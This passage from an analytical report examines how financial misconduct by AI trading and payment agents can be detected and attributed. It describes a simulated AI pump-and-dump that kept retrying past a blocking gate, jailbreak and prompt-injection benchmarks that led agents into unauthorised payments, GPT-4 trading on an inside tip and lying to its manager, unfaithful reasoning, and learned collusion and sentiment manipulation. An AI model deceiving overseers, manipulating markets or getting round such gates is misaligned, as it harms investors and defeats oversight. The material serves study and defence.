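
1. An *attempt pattern* has messages or requests that fit the definition of the scheme.
2. A *state-linked pattern* also has the expected changes in positions or balances.
3. A *consequential pattern* also has evidence that another participant lost money, or found it harder to sell, because of the scheme.

HappyTrader's cash balance shows why they place the MOON episode at the second level and no higher. It fell from 8,990 to 4,990 USDT (a dollar stablecoin) in cycle 2 and rose to 9,130 in cycle 3. If both changes came from trading MOON, HappyTrader had already recovered more than it spent and still held half of the tokens. GoldenWhale's final sale appears to have brought in about a tenth as much per token as HappyTrader's. Anyone still holding MOON by then had probably lost money on paper, but the published records do not show who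 that was or what they had paid.

The study's equally demanding definition of coordination requires a plan, public or private, and complementary actions by more than one agent. Simultaneous trades are not enough, because many traders react to the same news. Trading programs can also learn to collude without communicating, which leaves no messages to find.

### What the gate's counts mean

In the four gated runs, the gate recorded 5,435 requests and labelled 2,878 of them as suspected misconduct. It blocked 503 of these, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266.

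| Gate's label | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | 452 | 207 | 45.8% |
| Liquidity exploitation | 509 | 138 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messaging | 156 | 20 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading | 745 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Front-running | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how much a single request reveals. When a token's creator tries to sell, the request and the agent's own recent history already look suspicious, whereas detecting coordination depends on what other agents do. This explanation is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it. The gate both labeled the requests and ruled on them, so the 4.0% for wash trading could mean that it let real wash trades through or that it mislabeled hundreds of harmless trades. Someone would have to label the requests independently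 to find out which.

The counts also depend on what else the agents are doing. In both gated runs with falling prices, the share of requests that the gate flagged or blocked fell from about half (49% and 58%) in the early cycles to about a fifth (19% and 23%) in the late ones. Over the same period, requests to collect trading fees grew to 72% of all requests in one run and 61% in the other. The software required every agent to make at least one financial request per cycle and suggested fee collection as a fallback. The lower alert rate therefore doesn't show that the agents had given up their schemes.

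When prices were rising, GoldenWhale's portfolio gained 5% and 9% in the two gated runs, compared with 28% and 65% in the other two. This is consistent with the gate making the scheme less profitable, but two runs of each kind are too few to establish that, and the agents' results varied greatly between repeated runs.

The experiment also does not test whether AI agents would think of such a scheme themselves. The prompts instructed the whale to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract retail buyers and plan an exit, and gave MOON as an example name. The retail agents' prompts instructed them to rely on confident social signals. The model chose the wording, the timing and the individual requests.

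Two of the researchers, who did not know which runs had a gate, independently searched all 576 cycles for relevant records. They agreed on 563, and a third researcher decided the rest. They were judging only which cycles were relevant, so their agreement does not validate the gate's labels. The researchers chose the MOON run because its records were detailed enough to reconstruct, and they don't present it as typical.

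### Refused and cancelled requests

A list of completed trades shows no sale by GoldenWhale before cycle 53, but the gate's log shows five earlier attempts, the first only two cycles after the launch. An investigator needs those refused requests to judge whether the sale was part of the original plan.

In the experiment, each of the gate's verdicts applied to one request, and GoldenWhale could try again in the next cycle. The request in cycle 53 received a Flag under a different label, liquidity exploitation, and the tokens were gone by the end of the cycle. Li and colleagues suggest that a policy should carry unresolved risk from a blocked request over to retries and related assets, without treating each flag as proof of misconduct.

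Stored refusals are hard to count because software often repeats a request after a time-out. Four identical entries may come from four decisions by the agent, or from one decision and three automatic retries. A detector can distinguish these cases if each request carries a key that stays the same across retries, like the one that prevents duplicate Coinbase payments.

Cancelled orders matter most for detecting spoofing, which means placing orders to influence other traders, without intending to trade, and then cancelling them. A trade history omits these orders, so someone who has only trades from a public blockchain can't detect spoofing on an exchange that keeps its order book off the blockchain. An order history isn't enough on its own either, because market makers cancel orders all day as prices change. The study's definition of spoofing therefore also requires that the cancellation follow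 a reaction from the market.

### Accounts under other names

Entity resolution means working out which accounts, wallets and agents belong to the same person or firm. Banks and exchanges can start from identity documents. Outsiders rely on indirect signs such as shared funding, similar names or accounts created within minutes of each other. Software typically compares accounts in pairs and links those with enough signs in common. It then groups all accounts joined by a chain of links, so if A is linked to B and B to C, all three are grouped together even if nothing connects A to C directly.

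Chains make the method powerful because few owners leave the same traces on all their accounts. Chains also let one mistake affect many accounts. Suppose an exchange reviews any owner who withdraws more than \$10,000 in a day. One owner withdraws \$4,000 from account A, \$3,500 from B and \$3,000 from C. Another owner withdraws \$2,000 from account D and \$4,500 from E.

| Links between accounts | Totals | Result |
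|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, D–E (all correct) | \$10,500 and \$6,500 | Review of the first owner |
| A–B, D–E (B–C missing) | \$7,500, \$3,000 and \$6,500 | No review |
| A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E (C–D wrong) | \$17,000 | Review of both owners as one |
| A–B, C–D, D–E (both errors) | \$7,500 and \$9,500 | No review |

When a detector adds up a group's withdrawals, missed links can only lower the total and wrong links can only raise it. In the last row, the two errors don't cancel out. The total that includes D and E is \$3,000 too high, and the owner who exceeded the limit still isn't reviewed.

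Wash trading detectors are even more sensitive to wrong links. If software wrongly joins a group of m accounts to a group of n, m × n new pairs of accounts appear to have one owner. In the example, the link between C and D creates 3 × 2 = 6 such pairs, and every genuine trade between the two accounts in a pair now looks like an owner trading with themselves. If the software misses a real link, an owner's trades between their own accounts look like trades between strangers.

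The cut-off for linking accounts determines whether false links or missed links are more common, and the right cut-off depends on the action taken on a link. A weak link may justify asking a customer for documents, but freezing an account requires much better evidence. For example, linking wallets by shared funding would wrongly combine all the customers of a platform that funds their agents' wallets from one treasury.

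Companies also create the reverse problem when several agents share one account or key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. With a shared key, the log cannot show whether the agent that changed a supplier's bank details also paid the supplier, so nobody can enforce separation of duties between the agents.

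### Records that arrive late or out of order

A check can only use the records that have reached it. Suppose the purchasing agent with the \$250 daily limit makes its three purchases of \$90 through different systems, and the record of the second purchase arrives an hour late. When the agent requests the third, the known total is \$90, so the check allows the purchase and records a total of \$180. The late record then brings the total to \$270. A monitor can still report the violation at that point, but it is too late for a gate to block the purchase.

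One solution is to wait until every system confirms it has no earlier purchases to report, but this delays every payment. A better solution for spending limits is to count each purchase against the limit when the agent requests permission, then release the amount if the purchase fails. This works only if all requests go through the same counter.

Some rules also depend on the order of events. Suppose a company forbids payments to a supplier for three days after a change of bank details. Someone changes the details at 2 p.m. on a system whose clock is ten minutes fast, so the log records the change at 2.10 p.m. The payment leaves at 2.05 p.m. from a system with a correct clock. When the records are sorted by time, the payment appears before the change, which the rule allows. If the payment record included the version number of the supplier's file that the agent had read, the true order would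 be clear.

Coarse timing causes a similar problem in the MOON records. The exchange saved balances only after all ten agents had taken their turns, and the log has no identifier linking requests to ledger entries. GoldenWhale's tokens disappeared in the same cycle as its flagged request, but another request in that cycle could have moved them. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim that the flagged request caused the sale.

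### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Many of these gaps would be smaller if each record named the agent that caused it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows that an AI agent was involved in an interaction, and may show which one. It can accompany a payment request, just as a browser's name accompanies a request for a web page. It can also point to an "agent card", a file with details such as the agent's permissions, its user and the company that runs it. If several people report the same agent for fraud, a regulator could use the card to find that company and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

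Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. The company that runs the agent can log nearly everything, while a bank or data seller can log only its own dealings with the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that investigators may need to combine the logs of several agents, for example if a user starts a new agent with the memory of an old one. A running total that restarts with each new agent would miss a scheme that continues from one to the next.

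At the end of 2025, few agents identified themselves to outsiders. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no sign that they disclose by default that they are AI. Seven published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six used browser identities that resemble those of human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, which lets websites verify where the requests came from.

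Payment companies have gone further, mainly for card purchases:

- Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol on the same signature standard that ChatGPT Agent uses. It lets merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved.
- The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, set up working groups on agent authentication and payments in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Mastercard contributed a framework for a shared record of what the user approved.
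- Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a "Know-Your-Agent" project in September 2026 to recognise agents across their networks. It covers payments in Singapore, and The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* describes the common principles as something the companies will now explore.
- The Monetary Authority of Singapore published a framework in July 2026 that includes a tamper-evident log of every decision about an agent's actions. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the framework is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

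The closest proposal to a shared transaction history is a draft framework published in September 2026 by EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind payment card specifications. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to \$300 a month on groceries. Under the draft, authorised companies in the payment chain could look up the consumer's instruction and its current state. This would help with agents that buy from many shops, because no single shop can see the agent's total spending. EMVCo may later work on a standard way to mark a payment as made by an agent, but the draft doesn't include one.

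Lotfi and colleagues describe identifiers and logs as "neither standardized nor mandatory". This is still broadly true, because most recent work consists of drafts, voluntary frameworks and separate company systems. Records are especially weak when agents delegate tasks. Under A2A, the leading protocol for communication between agents, an agent that receives a task can identify only its immediate caller. If a purchasing agent delegates to a second agent and that one to a third, the third agent's records may not show whose money it is spending. Technical standards exist for passing on the whole chain of delegation, but A2A does not require them.

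Identifiers also don't establish beneficial ownership. A signature can prove that a request came from a particular company's agent, but the gains and losses may belong to a customer or to someone behind the customer. In the invented wash trading case, even if both agents identified themselves correctly, the exchange would still need to know that one firm owns both accounts. People can also run agents on their own computers without any identifier, so a request without one doesn't necessarily come from a human.

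### Gaps that later analysis cannot fill

An investigator can close some gaps with more time or better software, but others are permanent. Three of the limits that Kurady and colleagues list for their proposed detector are especially relevant to financial records: deleted evidence, fragmented identities and hidden agent memory.

If a program deletes evidence from a log instead of marking it as dismissed, no later calculation on that log can recover it. Kurady and colleagues call detection impossible in principle in this case. That is right for a single log, but payments usually leave copies elsewhere. Suppose the manufacturer's agent overwrites the supplier's old account number with the new one. The supplier's file then doesn't show the change, but the bank's record of earlier payments still contains the old number. An agent's decision to dismiss a warning about the email has no such copy,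 so it can't be recovered if the agent's software discards the warning.

An agent may act on notes from earlier sessions, retrieved documents or reasoning that its software never logs. If the software saved the notes, investigators can add them to the history later. If it overwrote them, investigators can ask the model why it made a payment, but the model writes its answer after the event, and that answer may not match what led to the payment.

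Fragmented identities are different because the transactions survive. Keeping more of them does not help if the detector has grouped the accounts wrongly, as Kurady and colleagues note. But a company register, a court order or a leaked customer list can reveal the true owner years later, and an investigator can then recalculate every total. Investigators can also correct for late records, as long as each one shows its place in the sequence.

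Companies therefore need to decide what to keep before they know which pattern they will look for. A monthly total takes almost no space, but it can't be broken back down into individual payments when an investigator learns that two of the payees were the same person. Keeping every original record allows any later calculation but takes more space as the history grows.

### Sharing records between institutions

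A person who deposits \$6,000 in cash at one bank and \$5,000 at another on the same day triggers no report under the \$10,000 rule, because each bank adds up only its own transactions. Splitting the money to avoid a report is still structuring, since the US ban covers transactions at one or more institutions, but neither bank can detect it alone. Nor can a single institution detect an owner who buys a token on one exchange and sells it on another, or diverted money that passes through three banks in an hour.

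Pooling records would fill this gap, and it improved detection in the simulation by Altman and colleagues, but the evidence is limited to simulated banks whose records fit together perfectly. Real institutions would first have to work out which of their accounts belong to the same customer, and the number of possible mistakes grows faster than the number of accounts. An exchange with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs to compare. Two such exchanges would compare 100 million pairs in total if each worked alone, but 200 million if they pooled their accounts. At one wrong link per 10 million pairs, pooling would raise the number of wrong links from 10 to 20, and the additional 10 would all connect customers of different exchanges.

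Privacy is the stronger objection. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people now do themselves, records about agents amount to records about their users, and governments or companies could use those records for surveillance. Data protection law also restricts what companies may keep and share. Some model providers promise business customers not to log their inputs and outputs, which protects trade secrets but leaves investigators without the messages they would need.

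Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how detailed the records are and how many each party can obtain. Detecting many patterns takes much less than a full transaction history. To apply a limit across several banks, a central body needs one daily total per person and a reliable way to match people across them. It can request records of individual payments once a total exceeds the limit. Finding wash trading across exchanges requires more detail, because the detector has to compare the size and time of individual trades.

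Existing law permits some information sharing. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions that have notified FinCEN exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from liability when they do. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows institutions to form information-sharing partnerships under conditions that include data protection safeguards. For derivatives, according to Chan and colleagues, the US regulator, the CFTC, itself collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their positions across accounts and brokers.

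These routes were designed for financial institutions and their regulators. A manufacturer that runs a payment agent, or a software company that only supplies one, can't use section 314(b). Yet those companies hold the prompts, messages and tool calls, the kind of record that connected GoldenWhale to CryptoGuru. A bank that suspects two agents of working together has to ask the companies to share these records voluntarily, or report its suspicion to an authority that can demand them.

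## Intent, and how an agent comes to commit misconduct

The private messages in the MOON episode contained a plan to promote the token and then sell it. Transaction records rarely contain anything like that. They can support the claim that some trades or payments match a pattern, but showing that someone broke a rule or that someone is culpable requires other evidence.

For the invented firm whose two agents passed 1,000 tokens back and forth, trade records and ownership data are enough to establish the pattern. Whether the trades broke a rule depends on the exchange's terms, the token's legal status and, under some laws, the reason for the trades. Culpability depends on what people at the firm wanted, knew or failed to check. If two developers set up the agents separately and neither knew about the other, the records look the same, but nobody set out to deceive the market and the firm's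 fault is poor supervision.

### Laws that turn on purpose and laws that turn on effect

| Provision | Mental element |
|---|---|
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(1) | Purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance of active trading or of the market |
| US Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a) | None in the text on wash sales, but CFTC case law requires an intent to avoid market risk or price competition |
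| US structuring ban, section 5324 | Purpose of evading the reporting requirement |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on misleading trades and orders | None: an effect or likely effect is enough |
| EU Directive 2014/57/EU on criminal sanctions | Intention, in serious cases |

Under Article 12 of the EU regulation, a trade or order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article expressly includes orders from algorithmic strategies. Traders have a defence if they can establish that they had legitimate reasons for the trade and that it conformed to an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally approved. A firm that kept no record of why its agent traded would struggle to establish legitimate reasons. Purpose also matters when regulators set the penalty, because they weigh the offender's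 degree of responsibility.

The same two trades can therefore lead to different results. A US prosecutor who relies on section 9(a)(1) has to prove why the firm traded. An EU regulator can start from the misleading volume and leave the firm to justify the trades, as long as the regulation covers the asset.

Prosecutors seldom have a confession, so they infer purpose from conduct. They often infer that a trader who keeps losing money on purpose must be gaining something elsewhere. This inference is weaker for agents built on language models. In simulated markets, Lopez (2025) found that such agents follow their instructions even when this produces losses, and that they don't try to make money unless told to. An agent's steady losses may therefore result only from a bad instruction.

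### Four explanations for one record

Suppose a monitor finds that an agent changed a payee's details and paid the new account three days later, or that it bought a token, praised it publicly and then sold it. At least four explanations fit such a record.

| Explanation | Who may have had a wrongful purpose | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| A user or developer told the agent to do it | That person | Prompts and configuration |
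| Text from an outsider hijacked the agent | The outsider | The emails, files and web pages that the agent read |
| The agent learned it by training for profit | Possibly nobody | The reward, the training runs and the tests before launch |
| The agent unwittingly joined someone else's scheme | The organisers | The organisers' accounts and messages |

None of this evidence is in the transaction history. In some of the experiments on these explanations, the researchers wrote the misconduct into the agents' roles or tasks, while in others it appeared although nobody had asked for it.

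### When a user asks for it

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *FinVault* whether a person can talk a financial agent into breaking the rules. They built 31 simulated workplaces based on regulatory cases, including loan approval, cross-border payments and securities advice. Each has a database that the agent can change, permission checks and an audit log. The researchers planted 107 weaknesses, such as a way to obtain an approval without authority, and wrote eight hostile requests for each, for a total of 856 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the agent's actions met the conditions for that weakness, which could involve the action, the state of the database and the conversation so far.

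These are the results for six of the ten models, without added defences:

| Model | All attempts | Payment tasks | Securities tasks | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 53.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 19.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% | 20.6% |
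| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 2.9% | 26.2% |

The last column matters most where a user can keep trying. Haiku failed after the fewest attempts, but its failures involved 28 weaknesses, compared with 22 for Sonnet. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe the newest ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested three safety models that screen for hostile requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 61% of the attacks but flagged 30% of the legitimate requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged fewer legitimate requests (12%) but caught only 22% of the attacks.

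Every hostile request in FinVault aimed at a violation, so the benchmark measures how easily a user can lead an agent into misconduct. It does not measure whether agents would start misconduct themselves. The hostile user could also be someone outside the firm that runs the agent. In a loan approval task, for example, the user could be the applicant, and the firm would then be the victim.

That distinction affects how reassuring the low Claude rates should be. Yang and colleagues attribute them partly to a stricter separation between the developer's instructions and the user's input. This separation protects a firm from its users, but it doesn't protect the market when the developer wrote the bad instruction. In the simulated exchange of Li and colleagues, the whale planned a pump-and-dump because its assigned role included instructions to do so, even though it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

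Chat models mostly refuse plain requests for help with a crime. *FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 1,881 harmful requests, covering market manipulation, misappropriation of funds, money laundering and other offences. The five general-purpose models complied with almost none of them. Under three adversarial methods, average compliance with the English requests about financial crime rose to between 32% for Llama 3 and 94% for Mistral. Compliance was near zero without these methods partly because the benchmark includes only requests that Qwen2.5, one of the tested models, consistently refused. The models are also fairly small.

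A refusal depends on the model recognising the request as criminal. If a user asks one agent to sell 1,000 tokens at \$2 and another to buy them, each request looks ordinary on its own, so neither agent has a reason to refuse.

### When outside text takes over

An agent that reads email, documents and web pages may treat text in them as instructions. A third party can use such text to insert another goal into a task, even when the user's own request was legitimate.

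Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested this alongside direct requests from hostile users. They built more than 50 simulated services in 14 domains, including copies of PayPal and the brokerage app Robinhood. An automated attacker searched for approaches that worked, and people reviewed the results. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, including 3,876 attacks. A program decides whether each attack succeeded by inspecting the service afterwards, for example by checking whether an unauthorised payment went out.

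Across all domains, attacks by third parties succeeded most often against agents built with Google's development kit (55.7% of attempts). Attacks by hostile users succeeded most often against the open-source agent OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.6%). Claude Code had the lowest rates, but attacks on it still succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

Attacks succeeded less often on PayPal, shopping and travel booking than on email, chat and calendars. Agents often ignored instructions planted in these finance-related services, which Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute to the services' sensitive nature. The result is encouraging, but a payment agent seldom works with a payment service alone. In one of their examples, the agent changes a saved contact and later sends a deposit to that contact. The payment matches the record on file because the agent altered the record, much as in the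 invented manufacturer's case.

The testers supplied the misconduct here too, and they optimised their attacks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents get hijacked in ordinary use. But the tests show that an agent can make an unauthorised payment even when neither its user nor its developer intended any wrongdoing.

The manufacturer's case also differs slightly from a hijacking, because the email gave the agent false information that a human clerk might have believed too. False or altered information can distort trades in the same way. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes an experiment at the University of Liechtenstein in which Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov built ten trading models that read financial news. Headline changes that human readers would barely notice misled all ten. In the worst case, tampering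 that targeted one stock on one day cut a model's return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points. An investigator with only the trades would see an odd purchase and no reason for it.

### When an agent learns it from profit

The hardest cases for the law come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earned the most. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs trained this way can sustain the profits of a cartel "without agreement, communication, or intent".

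Goldstein (2026) describes the experiment in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. A few speculators receive information about the value of an asset and decide how heavily to trade on it. If they all trade aggressively, the price moves quickly and they reduce each other's profits. A cartel would trade less on the same information and earn more over time. The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and compared the programs' profits with those of competing speculators and of a perfect cartel.

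A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how well action a pays in situation s. After each trade it updates the entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next situation).

The number α sets the weight of the latest experience, and γ sets the weight of future profits. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, less often as training goes on. Nothing in the formula refers to the other traders.

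The programs earned collusive profits when the market had little random trading and when it had a lot, but not in between. Two separate mechanisms produced these profits.

When there was little noise, the programs learned a price trigger, in which an unusual price sets off a period of aggressive trading. In an invented example, each speculator earns 6 per round if all show restraint and 4 if all trade aggressively. A speculator who trades aggressively while the others show restraint earns 9 that round. If the resulting unusual price sets off three rounds of aggressive trading by everyone, that speculator earns 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 21 over four rounds, compared with 24 from restraint. After enough repetitions, a program learns to keep showing restraint.

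When there is a lot of noise, prices reveal too little for such threats to work. In this case, the programs gave up aggressive trading after unlucky losses. Suppose a program's estimate is 10 for an aggressive order and 5 for a cautious one, α is 0.3, and future profits don't count. One unlucky loss of 30 lowers the aggressive estimate to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. The program then nearly always chooses the cautious order, and may seldom try the aggressive one again even if it pays better on average. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". When every speculator makes this mistake, they all profit from it.

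Each program in these experiments was rewarded for its own profit, and nobody asked it to collude. The resulting record would be very hard to recognise as misconduct. The traders buy somewhat less than their information would justify, but an outsider doesn't have that information, and the record contains no messages, matched orders or circular token transfers.

A second project by the same researchers produced something closer to a pump-and-dump. It concerns AI planning, which the abstract in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes as anticipating how present actions shape the future conditions that determine payoffs. According to Goldstein, when an asset's value rose, programs with this ability pushed its price up further, then traded it back down towards the true value. They profited from momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising.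 *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) summarizes the concern as informed AI speculators coordinating to manipulate such investors. Unlike the agents in the MOON episode, these programs had no promoter and sent no messages. They found the strategy themselves, although the researchers had put the momentum traders into the market.

It is an open question how far this carries over to real markets. Goldstein argues that laboratory results are more trustworthy for programs than for people, because a program cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory. But the simulated market also has to resemble a real one, and the programs are much simpler than a language model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents running on the same model may share their errors, which is one reason to expect related behaviour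 from language-model agents.

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, combined a reinforcement-learning trader with a small language model. The trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a sentiment between extremely negative and extremely positive, which the language model turned into a social media post. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. Both traded on a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. The learning trader's reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and Byrd notes that this trader had no information about what its actions meant.

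With posting off, the learning trader earned about \$533 per day and security on average. With posting on, it earned about \$803, or 50% more, and did better on seven of the nine. Byrd concludes that it learned to slant its posts for profit. He created the opportunity by giving the trader an audience that believed what it read, but he never asked for manipulation. He had found in an earlier study that a learning trader can learn to spoof in much the same way.

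The size of the effect is uncertain. Each set-up had only 20 trials per security, and daily profits on most securities varied by well over \$1,000, so chance could explain part of the difference. The comparison was also with a trader that posted nothing. A trader that posted random moods would have been a better control for whether the slant itself increased profits. The follower's average loss grew only from about \$17 to \$20, so nearly all of the gain came from the replayed orders, which could not react to what the trader was doing.

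### When an agent joins a scheme unwittingly

Byrd's follower is the closest experimental case of an agent that helps a scheme without being part of it. It buys when the posts are cheerful, and its purchases can move the price in the manipulator's favour. Byrd's November 2025 conference paper is titled *The Accidental Pump and Dump*. The word "accidental" fits the follower even better than it fits the learning trader, whose manipulation nobody planned.

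The researcher wrote rules that made the follower gullible, as Li and colleagues did with their retail agents. Neither experiment shows how often an agent with ordinary instructions would be deceived.

A detector can easily mistake such an agent for an accomplice. HappyTrader bought MOON in the same cycle as the promoter and sold soon after, so by timing alone the two look like partners. Similar software can create the same impression without any scheme, since two agents that run on the same model and read the same headline may place matching orders within seconds of each other. The Straits Times also reports on a study of nearly a million institutional fund holdings by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen, who found that portfolios have become more alike as AI has spread through the industry.

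### Who answers for the agent

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can fine it or put it on trial. The dispute is about whether someone else is always liable under existing law for what the agent does.

On one view, whoever deploys an agent trades or pays through it. The orders leave from the firm's account, and the firm chose the model, the permissions and the goal. Where liability depends on effect, as under the EU regulation, the firm can be liable without a guilty mind. Duties to supervise work similarly. FINRA requires procedures against self-trades from related algorithms, and a firm can breach that duty regardless of any intent behind the trades. The US Commodity Exchange Act also treats the act of an agent or other person working for a company as the company's own act.

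The opposing view is that provisions like this assume a human being is involved. The Commodity Exchange Act speaks of an "agent, or other person" acting within "his employment or office", which describes a broker or an employee much better than a program. More importantly, attributing a program's act to a company does not give the company a purpose that nobody had. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that self-learning trading systems can undermine market abuse law because it rests on traditional tests such as intent and causation. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises the work of the legal scholar Tom Lin, who warns of threats to markets that are "too opaque to understand". Goldstein thinks regulators may have to change their reliance on evidence of communication or intent,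 because people could hardly collude without these but programs can.

Both sides are right about different cases. If a user told the agent to trade between two accounts, the user's purpose is the relevant one and the agent is a tool. If an outsider hijacked the agent, the purpose was the outsider's, and the remaining question about the firm is whether its controls were adequate. If the agent learned the conduct by itself and the offence requires a purpose, there is a gap, because no person had that purpose. The gap may close later. A firm that received an alert about its agent's trades, understood it and left the agent running can no longer say that nobody knew. The date of the first alert and the firm's response may therefore be more useful to an investigator than anything in the agent's code.

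In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when a program made the trades. After a fault on the exchange, trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the validity of the trades depended on what the seller knew. The court looked to the programmer's state of mind, which it could do because the software was deterministic and did only what its programmer had written. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent whose next action its developer cannot predict. The case was also a contract dispute rather than a prosecution.

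For payments, the question is usually who bears the loss. US federal law on electronic signatures accepts contracts that an "electronic agent" helped to form, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. It leaves open the difficult question of when an action is attributable. In the invented invoice case, the manufacturer would normally still owe the supplier \$4,200, and would have to recover the first payment from whoever sent the email.

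Financial regulators have so far tended to place responsibility on the deployer. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, issued in December 2025, lists risks from AI agents, such as acting without human approval or beyond their authority, making multi-step decisions that are hard to trace, and following badly designed rewards that could harm investors or markets. FINRA suggests that firms consider human oversight, limits on what agents may do, and a record of their actions and decisions. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority opened a review in January 2026 of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, including the effects of more autonomous systems. Its general position has been that existing rules on firms and their senior managers cover AI. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, took a similar position in 2024, before agents were common, saying that a firm's management remains responsible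 for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

None of these statements settles how to prove purpose when an agent acted on its own. A supervisory duty is not a substitute for a fraud charge, but it gives firms a reason to keep the records that such a charge, or a defence against it, would depend on.

### Stated reasoning as evidence of purpose

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. It is tempting to read this text as a confession or an alibi.

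An agent's written reasoning is worth taking seriously because the agent produces it before acting, which makes it better evidence than an explanation requested weeks later. It may quote the instruction or email that prompted a payment and so point investigators to the person behind it. It can also contradict what the agent tells its user. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader. It was under pressure to perform, received an inside tip, and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. Although nobody had asked it to trade illegally or lie, it often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason, while its private notes mentioned the tip.

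An agent's written reasoning may have little to do with what produced its action. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Even accurate reasoning might not reveal collusion, because every step could be innocent while the joint result is a cartel price. *Faithful yet collusive* states in its subtitle that monitoring a pricing agent's reasoning "cannot detect collusion". That paper is cited in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of language-model agents in markets.

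In Byrd's experiment, a trading agent that learned its own strategy set the mood of each post, and a separate language model wrote the post without access to the reason for that mood. Reading even 150,000 such posts would not reveal why the trading agent chose a cheerful mood. One post accused other traders of a pump-and-dump and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that had not taken place.

An agent's refusal can also be misleading. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built with the OpenAI and Google development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it. If the action was a payment, a reviewer who read only the final message would conclude that it had not gone out.

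Incriminating text deserves more weight than innocent text. A note such as "sell to the other account so that volume looks higher" is a strong lead, particularly if the trades match it, although an investigator must still check whether the agent copied the idea from something it had read. A note that gives a harmless reason does not clear anyone, and it may also sway the person or model that reviews the trade. Even a sincere-looking plan does not show what any person intended. To link the agent's notes to a culpable person, an investigator has to find out who wrote the instruction behind them, or who at the firm read them and let the agent continue.

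## Checking the history before a payment or order goes through

An investigator may need weeks to find out who wanted a payment and why, and by then the money has gone. A gate has to work before the payment or order goes through, so the suspicious pattern must be written as a rule that software can apply to the records available at that point.

### Rules about the past

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. A payment gate needs only the part that deals with the past. The main operator, ◆, means "once in the past". The formula ◆ approved(i) is true if someone has approved invoice i at any time up to now. A subscript limits how far back the operator reaches, so ◆₂₄ covers only the last 24 hours. The arrow → means "only if", and ¬ means "not".

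| Rule | In words | In symbols |
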